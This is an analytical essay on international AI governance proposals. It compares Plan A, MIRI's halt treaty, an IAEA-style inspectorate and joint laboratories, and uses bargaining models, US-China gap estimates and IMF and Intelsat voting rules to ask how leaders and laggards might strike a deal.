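Larsen, Dean and colleagues call their version Plan A. In their scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before their race would have produced superintelligence. Alexander (2026), who wrote a little of the scenario's text but gives his own opinions, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A*. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, in data centres that both governments audit. No model could exceed a set level of ability, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would hold that limit at the level of the best human experts, and use systems at that level to work out how to align stronger ones.

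According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator above them. Companies would have to make public how they train their models, but not their customers' conversations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a halt instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for this halt, which might have to last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Forethought's draft treaty starts to restrict members at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's ban. MIRI's ban would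 prevent anyone from retraining even DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running their existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

The draft also bans research into better ways of training general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think it necessary, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the limit on computing would no longer prevent its training. Governments could lower the limit every year, but eventually they would have to inspect home computers to enforce it.

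### An inspectorate before a laboratory

Other supporters of limits want an "IAEA for AI" to enforce them, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They think the world has too little enforcement and political will, and that more research would supply neither. In their view, a politically realistic CERN for AI would be one more laboratory, a few generations behind the leaders and unable to restrain them. They think a project that merged the leading companies and paused everyone else could restrain the leaders, but the companies would fight it. They therefore want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an agency to check compliance.

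The history they cite only partly supports them. Governments agreed in principle to protect the ozone layer in 1985, two years before they settled on specific controls in the Montreal Protocol. With nuclear weapons, the inspectorate came first. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. An inspectorate can evidently start work before the main limits exist, which somewhat strengthens the case for skipping the laboratory and somewhat weakens the case for agreeing on red lines first.

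The idea has some support from the companies it would restrain. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in calling for a body modelled on the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with enforcement mechanisms. An inspectorate would leave all three men in charge of their companies, while merging the companies into one project probably would not.

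### What leaders and laggards would get

| Proposal | The leader gives up | The leader keeps | A laggard gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Its lead and its companies' research secrets | Its companies, their sales and its own regulators | Published methods and time to catch up |
| MIRI's draft | Frontier training and research | Existing models and chips, and one of two council seats | Protection from a superintelligent rival; for China, the other seat |
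| IAEA for AI | The right to cross red lines, and some secrecy | Its companies, and any lead that stays within the lines | Common rules and inspections |
| Forethought's shared project | Some votes and profits, and independent frontier work | A majority of votes | Votes, equity and the right to buy advanced chips |

Limits can either preserve one state's lead over another or erase it. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a shared ceiling, the American companies reach it first and the Chinese companies catch up eight months later. If all training stops today, the Chinese companies stay eight months behind for as long as the halt lasts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty froze a ranking in this way by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. India has never signed it, largely for that reason.

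China should therefore prefer Plan A to a simple halt. Alexander reports that the authors expect China to agree partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". An American official would object to that same tie. Although their agreement freezes existing models, Scher and colleagues also admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", because the United States would lose the chance to turn its lead into superintelligence.

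An agreement that benefits China may not benefit its leaders. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario pointed out that Plan A would make ordinary Chinese citizens far richer while reducing the power of Xi and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Another replied that without the agreement those leaders would lose to the United States and might be overthrown or killed, but this gives them a reason to sign only if they already expect to lose.

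Countries with no frontier companies would get less say than in a shared project. Canada, for example, would have a vote in Forethought's project but not, at least initially, on the two-member council in MIRI's draft. Alexander describes such countries as observers who follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. He thinks including them is "a nice gesture" that the plan could do without. Kokotajlo, more ambitiously, wants many countries to have frontier companies. Under MIRI's draft, reluctant states might receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or face sanctions.

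Joint limits usually expose less technology than a joint laboratory would, because foreign engineers never join the team. This is broadly true of MIRI's draft, although Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could expose sensitive information. Plan A is an exception, because OpenAI would have to publish methods that a shared project could keep among its members. OpenAI's shareholders would still own the company, but it would be worth less, whereas Forethought's project would at least pay the companies it hired.

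### Watching a rival's chips

Joint limits require each government to check buildings that its rival owns, whereas in a joint laboratory its own staff could see the work. Plan A would begin with the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and few factories can make. Inspectors would follow these chips from the factory to licensed data centres. They would find most existing chips through sales records and the high power use of large sites, and then move them to licensed data centres too.

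Alexander reports the authors' estimate that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could easily afford this, since they already spend far more on defence, but the equipment would take another year or two to develop.

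Researchers are harder to count than chips, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch banned research. They find it somewhat reassuring that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political difficulty with others, such as detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. Drones are easier to hide than data centres, and armies do not want rivals to inspect their software.

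Even with perfect inspection, if the deal later collapsed, a new race would go faster than the old one because companies would have built many more data centres by then. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that, at a guess, ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast. A hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast, so the last ten months of work before superintelligence would take one month.

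Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both governments would have switches that could destroy the new data centres in either country. In case the switches failed or were tampered with, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. American companies would keep their property, but Beijing could destroy much of it. A president who refused to give Canada a vote in a shared project might well object even more to giving China that power.

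*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) questions whether a threat to destroy both countries' AI chips would be stable. A government can detect incoming missiles by radar, but it would have to rely on a panel of disagreeing experts to judge whether a rival's AI was about to take off. A government might also destroy the chips for another reason. China, for example, might gain from doing so if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

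Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying the factories and chipmaking machines at the start. If the deal failed, governments would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild them, which would leave time for another agreement. The project conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but added that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips.

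### Who moves the limit

States also have to agree on what the inspectors should forbid. *AI 2040* includes an example in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it because a model could then pick up new abilities after its safety tests. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

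*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the Plan A scenario has no procedure for making decisions. Governments normally sign agreements so that they have an orderly way to settle disputes. The paper suggests that Plan A probably lacks one because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want a third country to have the casting vote. One of the scenario's creators replied that case-by-case bargaining with open research would still be better than the current situation, and offered to adopt any better procedure that critics could find.

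MIRI's council could also deadlock, but the halt would then stay in place. Under Plan A, two governments that could not agree would keep the existing ceiling, but a new technique that no rule yet covered might spread while they argued. The members of a joint laboratory have to agree earlier on how to make decisions, because they cannot choose what to train until they do.

Supporters of Plan A do not expect it to be easy. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that they see about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. Alexander mentions New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that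 the war in Ukraine disrupted in 2023 and that expired in 2026.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese companies build heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. If he is right, the United States can gain some time without a deal. But Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

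### What a joint laboratory would add

Those who favour pooling can reply that one developer is easier to watch than several. With dozens of companies, inspectors must judge every training run and every new method. The commenter who wanted to destroy the factories imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that made its model subtly smarter. By the time a small American agency had asked about it, European and American companies had copied it. In a joint laboratory, American and Indian engineers would have been reading the same code.

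Pooling would mainly make it easier to supervise known projects, though. It would not make secret ones easier to find. Governments that had closed every other laboratory would still have to track chips and search for hidden data centres, as they would under Plan A.

A joint laboratory could also share benefits directly, whereas most limits give a lagging state only time and safety. A commentary from the research institute LawAI discusses a possible American-Chinese laboratory called OpenSeek, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one, so neither country would have to wait for the other's technology. But to keep OpenSeek ahead of every other laboratory, both governments would direct their AI investments into it, and the United States would give up much more than under an inspection agreement.

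States can combine joint limits with a joint laboratory, as the strictest proposals for a shared project do. MAGIC would ban advanced AI development everywhere outside its own laboratory, so its members would need nearly all the chip tracking in MIRI's draft as well as a budget, a staff and a voting rule. Members of Forethought's proposed project would likewise have to verify that nobody among them was training frontier models without approval. EFAI would need no such system, because it would not restrict other developers.

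Governments could also agree on limits first and decide about a laboratory later. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt they propose might be a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. This order suits a leader that is worried about misalignment but unwilling to share its technology yet. It is riskier for a laggard, which would have to stop trying to catch up before knowing what role, if any, it would have in the later project.

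## How the size of the lead changes which deals are possible

A state that is further ahead will demand better terms for pooling its AI development, but the laggard may also settle for less, because its prospects outside a deal get worse as the leader's get better. A large lead therefore does not necessarily make a deal harder to reach.

### What each side needs from a deal

This simple model is an illustration and does not come from a published paper. Two states can either race to superintelligence or develop it together. A race ends in disaster with probability dR, which leaves both states with nothing. Otherwise, the leader wins with probability p, and the winner takes a prize worth 1 while the loser gets nothing. Racing is therefore worth (1 − dR) × p to the leader and (1 − dR) × (1 − p) to the laggard.

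The joint project has its own probability of disaster, dJ, and slow decisions and security checks waste a fraction c of the prize. On average, this leaves the members an amount K to divide:

K = (1 − dJ) × (1 − c)

If the leader's share is s, it will join only if s × K is at least what it expects from racing. The laggard gets the rest and applies the same test. This gives two limits:

Lowest s the leader accepts = (1 − dR) × p / K

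Highest s the laggard accepts = 1 − (1 − dR) × (1 − p) / K

The zone of agreement lies between these limits, and its width is 1 − (1 − dR) / K. This width does not depend on p, the leader's chance of winning. When p rises, the minimum the leader demands and the maximum the laggard will concede rise by the same amount, so the zone shifts without getting narrower.

Suppose that the joint project has a 10% chance of disaster and wastes 5% of the prize, so K is 0.855.

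| Leader's chance of winning a race | Risk of disaster in a race | Leader needs at least | Laggard lets it have at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 49% | 67% |
| 90% | 30% | 74% | 92% |
| 60% | 15% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| 90% | 15% | 89.5% | 90.1% |

If racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, the zone is 18 points wide for both sizes of lead. At 15% it almost disappears, because the joint project itself loses 14.5% of the prize to disaster and waste. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk in their own model. On that assumption, two states would gain almost nothing from pooling unless they expected their project to be safer or less wasteful than the one in this example.

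Both governments would also gain more from a deal if disaster were worse than losing. Suppose they both value winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −1. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 15%, the zone then runs from about 84% to 96%. If the risk is 30%, the leader would settle for 50% and the laggard would join for nothing. A leader's beliefs about the danger can therefore matter more than the size of its lead.

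### The same arithmetic in bargaining over war

Political scientists use similar reasoning to ask why states ever fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that must divide $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

If one side had a 75% chance of winning instead, war would be worth $55 to it and $5 to its rival. It would then accept no less than $55, and its rival would concede up to $95. The zone is still $40 wide, the amount the two states save by not fighting. Powell (2006) works through the same point for territory in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A state that offers its rival just enough to prevent a war keeps everything the war would have destroyed.

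In Fearon's example, the harm from fighting stays the same however unequal the two sides are. An AI race may be different, because its danger could depend on the size of the lead.

### How a lead changes the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds AI first. Its safety level is the probability that the AI works instead of causing a disaster.

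Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The top team leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can overtake it by dropping its safety level to just under 0.2, and will do so because an almost 20% chance of a safe win is better than losing. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.3. The second team could then win only by abandoning safety altogether, which would gain it nothing. The leader wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.85 would cut that to 15%, and with a lead of 1 the leader could take every precaution.

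The leader always wins this kind of race, so the laggard would accept any share of a joint project. But the share the leader demands rises quickly with its lead. In the joint project described above, where K is 0.855, a leader that is 0.3 ahead would join for a 35% share, and one that is 0.6 ahead would want 70%. Once the lead passes 0.855, even a 100% share is not enough, because the leader can develop AI more safely alone. This is the situation in the last row of the table, where a large lead has also halved the danger and left only a very small range of deals that both sides would accept.

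In Roussel and colleagues' model, the situation is most dangerous when the two states are nearly level. Each is then tempted to speed up development, and a race is the only stable outcome unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful.

A laggard that is only moderately far behind may be more reckless than one that has caught up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Because the laggard's technology is less mature, it can match the performance of its rival's cautious version only by deploying its own most powerful one. It will take that risk if it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology gives it a real chance of winning. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance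 more safely, and the risk to both states falls.

A laggard waits rather than cutting corners if losing seems tolerable or its technology is too weak. In that case, a gap is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. A project that included only the United States and its allies would therefore prevent little dangerous racing among its members. Between the United States and China, a moderate gap could be the most dangerous and so leave the most room for a deal.

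In both models, the danger falls when the laggard has no hope of catching up, which is also when the leader has the least reason to share. Neither model uses data on actual AI races.

A leader might slow down without any deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies whose AI becomes dangerous when it advances beyond what safety research can handle. Both companies race if the danger is low. When it is high, they hold back, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is moderate, either both racing or both holding back can be stable, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a joint project would add most when the danger is moderate, because the two states would have reason to slow down anyway if it were obviously high.

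### Deals that stop short of a joint project

A leader that will not pool its development might still share some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, models a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The laggard gives up the pursuit of transformative AI, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

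When ordinary AI advances are valuable and the stakes of the race are high, this bargain can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, progress comes in separate steps. A laggard one step behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. A leader three steps ahead prefers to keep its discoveries because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Both cooperate only when the gap is two steps. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could start racing again, so the deal can last in cases where the leader would eventually stop making cash payments. Forethought's ban on independent frontier work would take away much of members' ability to resume racing.

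When ordinary advances are worth less, a state that is far enough behind will either accept such a deal or give up. A large lead then prevents a race but doesn't produce a shared project.

Sharing only safety research may not reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which two mildly hostile states refrain from using their most powerful technology if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both use it at every stage of the race. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the total risk, because the technology would become just safe enough for both states to use it. Larger safety improvements would eventually bring the total risk back down.

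### If the laggard doubts the promise

So far, the laggard has expected to receive whatever share it negotiated. Suppose instead that it sees only a 30% chance that the leader will honour its promise, and expects to get nothing otherwise. The leader has a 90% chance of winning a race, and the race has a 30% risk of disaster. The laggard needs a promised share of at least 27.3% to make up for its doubts, but the leader can't offer more than 26.3% without doing worse than it would by racing. They therefore make no deal, although both would gain from one if the laggard trusted the leader.

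With a smaller lead, the laggard would need more trust to join because it would be giving up a better chance of winning. If the leader had a 90% chance of winning, the laggard would join if it thought the leader was at least 31% likely to keep its promise. If the leader's chance were 60%, that threshold would rise to about 64%. A large lead therefore reduces how much trust the laggard needs, but it probably also makes the leader harder to trust, since a leader that no longer fears its partner can break its promises with less risk.

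These calculations are for a leader that intends to keep its word. A leader that planned to cheat would promise almost anything, so generous terms alone would not reassure a suspicious laggard. Forethought's kill switches are one attempt to make such promises credible.

Powell shows that even two perfectly informed states can fail to agree if power is about to shift quickly. This is a commitment problem, because the rising state will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. In his model of a territorial dispute between patient states, if war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, bargaining fails when one side's chance of victory is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. An intelligence explosion could easily change the odds that much. A small lead that both sides expect to grow quickly may therefore be harder to negotiate over than one that has been large for years.

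### When nobody knows who would win

If both governments think the race is close to even, neither knows whether a deal would deprive it of victory or save it from defeat. That uncertainty widens the range of deals both would accept if they dislike risk, but not if they care only about average outcomes. Fearon argues that leaders usually dislike risk when they might lose a war, because they want to keep the territory and power they have.

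Suppose that both governments value a quarter of the prize half as much as all of it. (The value of a share is its square root.) A government might value shares this way if the first quarter were enough to secure its survival. With a 30% risk of disaster in a race, the zone now runs from 23% to 90% if the leader has a 60% chance of winning, and from 52% to 99% if it has a 90% chance. Both zones are much wider than before, and the zone for the closer race is wider because its outcome is less certain.

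Roussel and colleagues study a pause rather than a joint project and find a similar effect. In their model, more uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and who could build it, makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions.

But uncertainty can also make racing less dangerous, and so make pooling less useful. Armstrong and colleagues' model includes a case with two bitterly hostile teams, where skill and skimping on safety count equally toward winning. The average risk of disaster is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, but 50% if they know neither their own nor their rival's. A team that does not know how close its rival is has less reason to sacrifice safety for a tiny advantage.

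Disagreement about who is ahead makes a deal harder to reach than shared uncertainty does. In Fearon's example, if each side is certain that it would win the war, each expects to gain $80, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. In the AI illustration, suppose American officials put their chance of winning at 90% and Chinese officials put China's at 40%. With a 30% risk of disaster, the Americans would want a share of at least 74%, but the Chinese would let them have at most 67%. At that level of risk, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 122%. With a 15% risk, the limit is barely above 100%, so even slight overconfidence would rule out a deal.

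The two governments could in principle compare evidence until they agreed, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so its claims may not convince the other. An AI company could prove its strength by showing a rival government its best unreleased model, though this would also show the rival what it had to match.

### Control that is hard to divide

The illustration also assumes that the states can divide the prize in any proportion. They could divide profits or computing time this way, but perhaps not the authority to use a superintelligence in a military crisis, when one government might have to make the final decision. Suppose the only possible arrangements are American control, Chinese control, or equal control in which each government can veto the other.

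If the risk of disaster is 30% and the United States has a 60% chance of winning, both countries would accept a deal that gives the United States between 49% and 67% of control, so they could agree to share control equally. If its chance of winning is 90%, the acceptable range is just as wide but runs from 74% to 92%. No available arrangement falls within that range, because equal control would give the United States too little and sole US control would give China nothing. A large lead can therefore prevent a deal over control that can't be finely divided, even if it would not prevent one over money.

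Side payments might solve this. The United States could keep full control and pay China something worth between 8% and 26% of the prize. Fearon gives examples of states selling even territory, including the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska. Weighted votes might also divide control more finely, at least in theory.

Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states that cannot divide something could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a fight, and avoid the damage of fighting. A draw that gave the United States an 80% chance of controlling superintelligence and China a 20% chance would be better for both than the race in the second row of the table. But no government would rely on such a draw, because nobody could stop the loser from starting its own programme or the winner from using its new power as it liked.

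The same difficulty affects side payments. If China's leaders thought an American superintelligence could overthrow them, they would doubt they would still be in power to spend the money.

### Joint ventures between unequal companies

Companies also decide whether to pool research with stronger or weaker competitors, and economists have better data on companies than on states. In *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007) studied research joint ventures using data from the US National Cooperative Research Act, which reduces the antitrust risks of such ventures. They found that differences in size discourage companies from forming ventures together, while cost-sharing is an important reason to join.

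Earlier work had mostly explained these ventures by shared costs and by the wish to benefit from discoveries that would otherwise leak to competitors. *Why Firms Form Research Joint Ventures*, a 1997 paper by the same three economists, added two factors: how much the companies differed and whether their products complemented each other. An engine maker has less to fear from improving an aircraft maker's technology than from improving another engine maker's.

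A larger company may hesitate to do joint research with a smaller competitor because the research would help the competitor catch up. The United States would have the same reason to hesitate with China. It would have less reason to hesitate with the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines complement American models, just as aircraft complement engines.

Sharing costs could also make a deal possible when fear of disaster does not. Suppose the joint project saves 5% of the prize by avoiding duplicate training runs and data centres, instead of wasting 5%. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 15%, the range of shares for the leader that both sides would accept widens from less than one percentage point to about ten, and now runs from 81% to 91%.

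The comparison with companies is limited because a company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, while a state can usually do little about a great power that breaks a treaty. Companies also rarely form joint ventures to prevent a catastrophe, so the findings cannot show how much a shared danger would offset a larger partner's reluctance.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 differ widely, partly because they measure different things. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. Bloomberg Intelligence credited the narrowing to models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put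 the gap at about 3%, but the newspaper is state-run and has some interest in reporting success.

Other estimates measure the lead in time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla finding that Chinese models with public weights trail the American frontier by four months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. He pointed to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

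These figures may be consistent. A 3% difference in test scores could represent several months of work, and scores tend to bunch together when the best models have nearly mastered a test. The nine-month gap is also a possible future one, while Mozilla's four-month figure is for existing models.

All such comparisons probably miss some of the American lead, or some of China's progress, because companies do not release everything they have. Fudenberg and Koh show that a company that can hide its progress until it deploys a new model has more reason to break an understanding to slow down, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This incentive grows the longer the progress stays hidden.

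A state's chance of winning depends on how far away superintelligence is, as well as on the size of its lead. A four-month lead might matter little if superintelligence were five years away, since export controls, new discoveries or a shortage of electricity could reverse it several times. The same lead might be nearly decisive if superintelligence were six months away. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree that China is four months behind and still disagree about what share of a joint project it should get.

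In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down, a question that matters if the United States is considering a slowdown. They distinguish what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and American companies could do something about it.

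If China depends heavily on American progress, its prospects outside a deal are weaker than a four-month gap suggests, and the United States could weaken them further before negotiations began. In the simple model, China's weaker prospects would entitle the United States to a larger share. They might also make a deal less likely, depending on whether China gave up the race or took more risks to stay in it.

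## Voting shares: what the IMF and Intelsat show

Even if leading and lagging states agreed on how to divide the benefits of a joint project, they would still have to agree on how to divide the votes. Two older organisations faced much the same problem: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network and is Forethought's model for a joint project. Both gave more votes to members that paid in more, and the United States dominated both at first. It agreed after seven years to give up control of Intelsat, but it still has a veto at the IMF after eight decades.

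### How the IMF turns money into votes

Every IMF member has a quota, a sum of money that determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow. Under limits that the IMF published in 2016, a member could normally borrow 145% of its quota in a year and 435% in total. The Fund also distributes new special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that governments can exchange for currency, to members in proportion to their quotas.

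Since 2008 a formula has guided the size of quotas. It combines four of a country's shares of world totals, with weights that the IMF chose as a compromise:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Openness measures trade and other payments across the country's borders. Variability measures how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate from year to year, which suggests how likely it is to need a loan. Raising the total to the power of 0.95 helps small countries slightly. If one country's total is 200 times another's, its calculated share is only about 153 times as large. The Fund then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

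Governments treat the result as a starting point and negotiate the actual quotas. They then convert quotas into votes by giving each member one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus an equal number of basic votes. Under the reform that the IMF (2010) set out, basic votes make up 5.502% of the total. With 191 members, each gets about 0.029% of all votes this way. The United States has 17.43% of quotas, so its share of the votes is:

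0.945 × 17.43% + 0.029% ≈ 16.5%

The Marshall Islands, with 0.001% of quotas, gets about 0.03% of the votes. That is thirty times its quota share, but still far too little to affect a decision.

### Who can block a decision

The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that the Fund can approve loans and many policies by a simple majority, while major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes. If the United States votes against a proposal that needs 85%, the other 190 members together have only 83.5%. Most of these decisions used to need 80%, but members raised the threshold in the 1970s, when the American share was falling towards 20%.

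Other countries can also block such decisions if they act together. Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands together have just over 15% of the votes, which is enough. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short with about 14.1%, although they have far more people and a larger combined economy than the four European countries. One percentage point of the vote can therefore matter a great deal if it takes a group past the 15% threshold, but hardly matters otherwise.

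Changing IMF quotas requires 85% of the votes. Changing the quota formula does too (Boston University, 2025), so the United States and Europe can each veto a new formula. A member must also consent to any change in its own quota. Its share can still shrink without its consent if other members' quotas grow faster, but those increases need 85% of the votes.

### Why China's share trails its economy

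In 2006 members agreed on a first round of quota increases for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which the IMF considered the most under-represented countries. They adopted the present quota formula two years later. In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a larger reform that doubled total quotas and moved some shares to emerging economies.

That reform took effect only in January 2016. The Obama administration had supported it, but Congress did not approve the American part until December 2015. The United States' share of votes fell only slightly, from 17.02% before the 2006 increases to 16.48% under the 2010 plan. China's share roughly doubled, from about 3% to about 6%.

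China's share has barely changed since. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists China's quota as 6.40% of the total and Japan's as 6.47%, although China's economy is more than four times as large. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) contrasts China's economic rise with its "static voting power".

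The next reform, the 16th General Review of Quotas, would raise every member's quota by 50% and so leave all shares unchanged. The governors approved it in December 2023. They asked for a new formula by June 2025, according to Tran's *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*. They expected the increase to take effect in November 2024, once members with 85% of quotas had consented.

By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented to the quota increase, but the United States had not. Even if every other member had consented, the total would have reached only about 82.6%, so the United States could hold up the increase by doing nothing. The Fund extended the deadline to May 2026 and then, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), to 15 November.

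In April, the Fund's head was optimistic about winning Congress's approval during the year, Reuters reported in *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure it in mid-October, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Days later, at the Fund's meetings in Bangkok, China's central bank governor urged countries that had not finished their domestic procedures to do so quickly. He also wanted agreement on a new formula and a timetable for a meaningful shift in shares, TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* reports.

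The formula was by then more than a year late. In April 2026 members had agreed on principles for the next review, but not on the numbers. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026) call for shares that better reflect countries' positions in the world economy, but also for "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The second principle gives a country with a shrinking economy a good argument for delay. Bessent also says any realignment should reflect members' positions in the world economy and use a new formula.

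The arithmetic helps explain the delay. The United States would keep its veto only if its quota share stayed above about 15.8%, so it can give up only about 1.6 percentage points. If a reform doubled China's quota share to 12.8%, still well below its share of the world economy, other members would have to give up 6.4 points. For the United States to keep its veto, at least 4.8 of those points would have to come from other countries, which is more than Britain's entire quota share. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in a paper on reforming the IMF and World Bank, describe the United States and Japan as reluctant to substantially enlarge China's role.

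China helped create a bank with rules it likes better, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 and also weights votes. China has about 26% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75%, so it can veto them. China evidently accepts vetoes in principle, despite its objection to the IMF.

A lagging state that is growing fast should therefore expect its initial vote share to last, unless the founders agree in advance on how to change it. It should also expect delays after an apparent agreement, because the American president can accept a deal that Congress then leaves unapproved for years. The IMF can tolerate such delays because it can borrow money in other ways. An AI project that needed a much larger data centre every year could not wait six years for promised money, as the IMF did from 2010 to 2016.

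### Intelsat's temporary majority

Intelsat began with interim agreements in August 1964, when the United States had a commanding lead in communications satellites. The United States participated through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose and that also managed the whole system. Votes were proportional to investment. The United States had 61%, Western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% between them. New members could buy in and reduce everyone else's share, but their combined share was capped at 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

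Important decisions at Intelsat needed the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had fewer votes than that, so the Western Europeans could block a decision if they stayed united.

The Europeans accepted a junior position partly because the terms were temporary. They expected to know more about satellites in a few years and wanted to renegotiate then. Negotiations began in 1969 and produced permanent agreements in 1971, which took effect in 1973. After that, a member's use of the satellites determined its investment, and with it most of its voting weight. No government's representative could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, however many votes those three had. The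 United States could therefore block a decision only if at least three others joined it.

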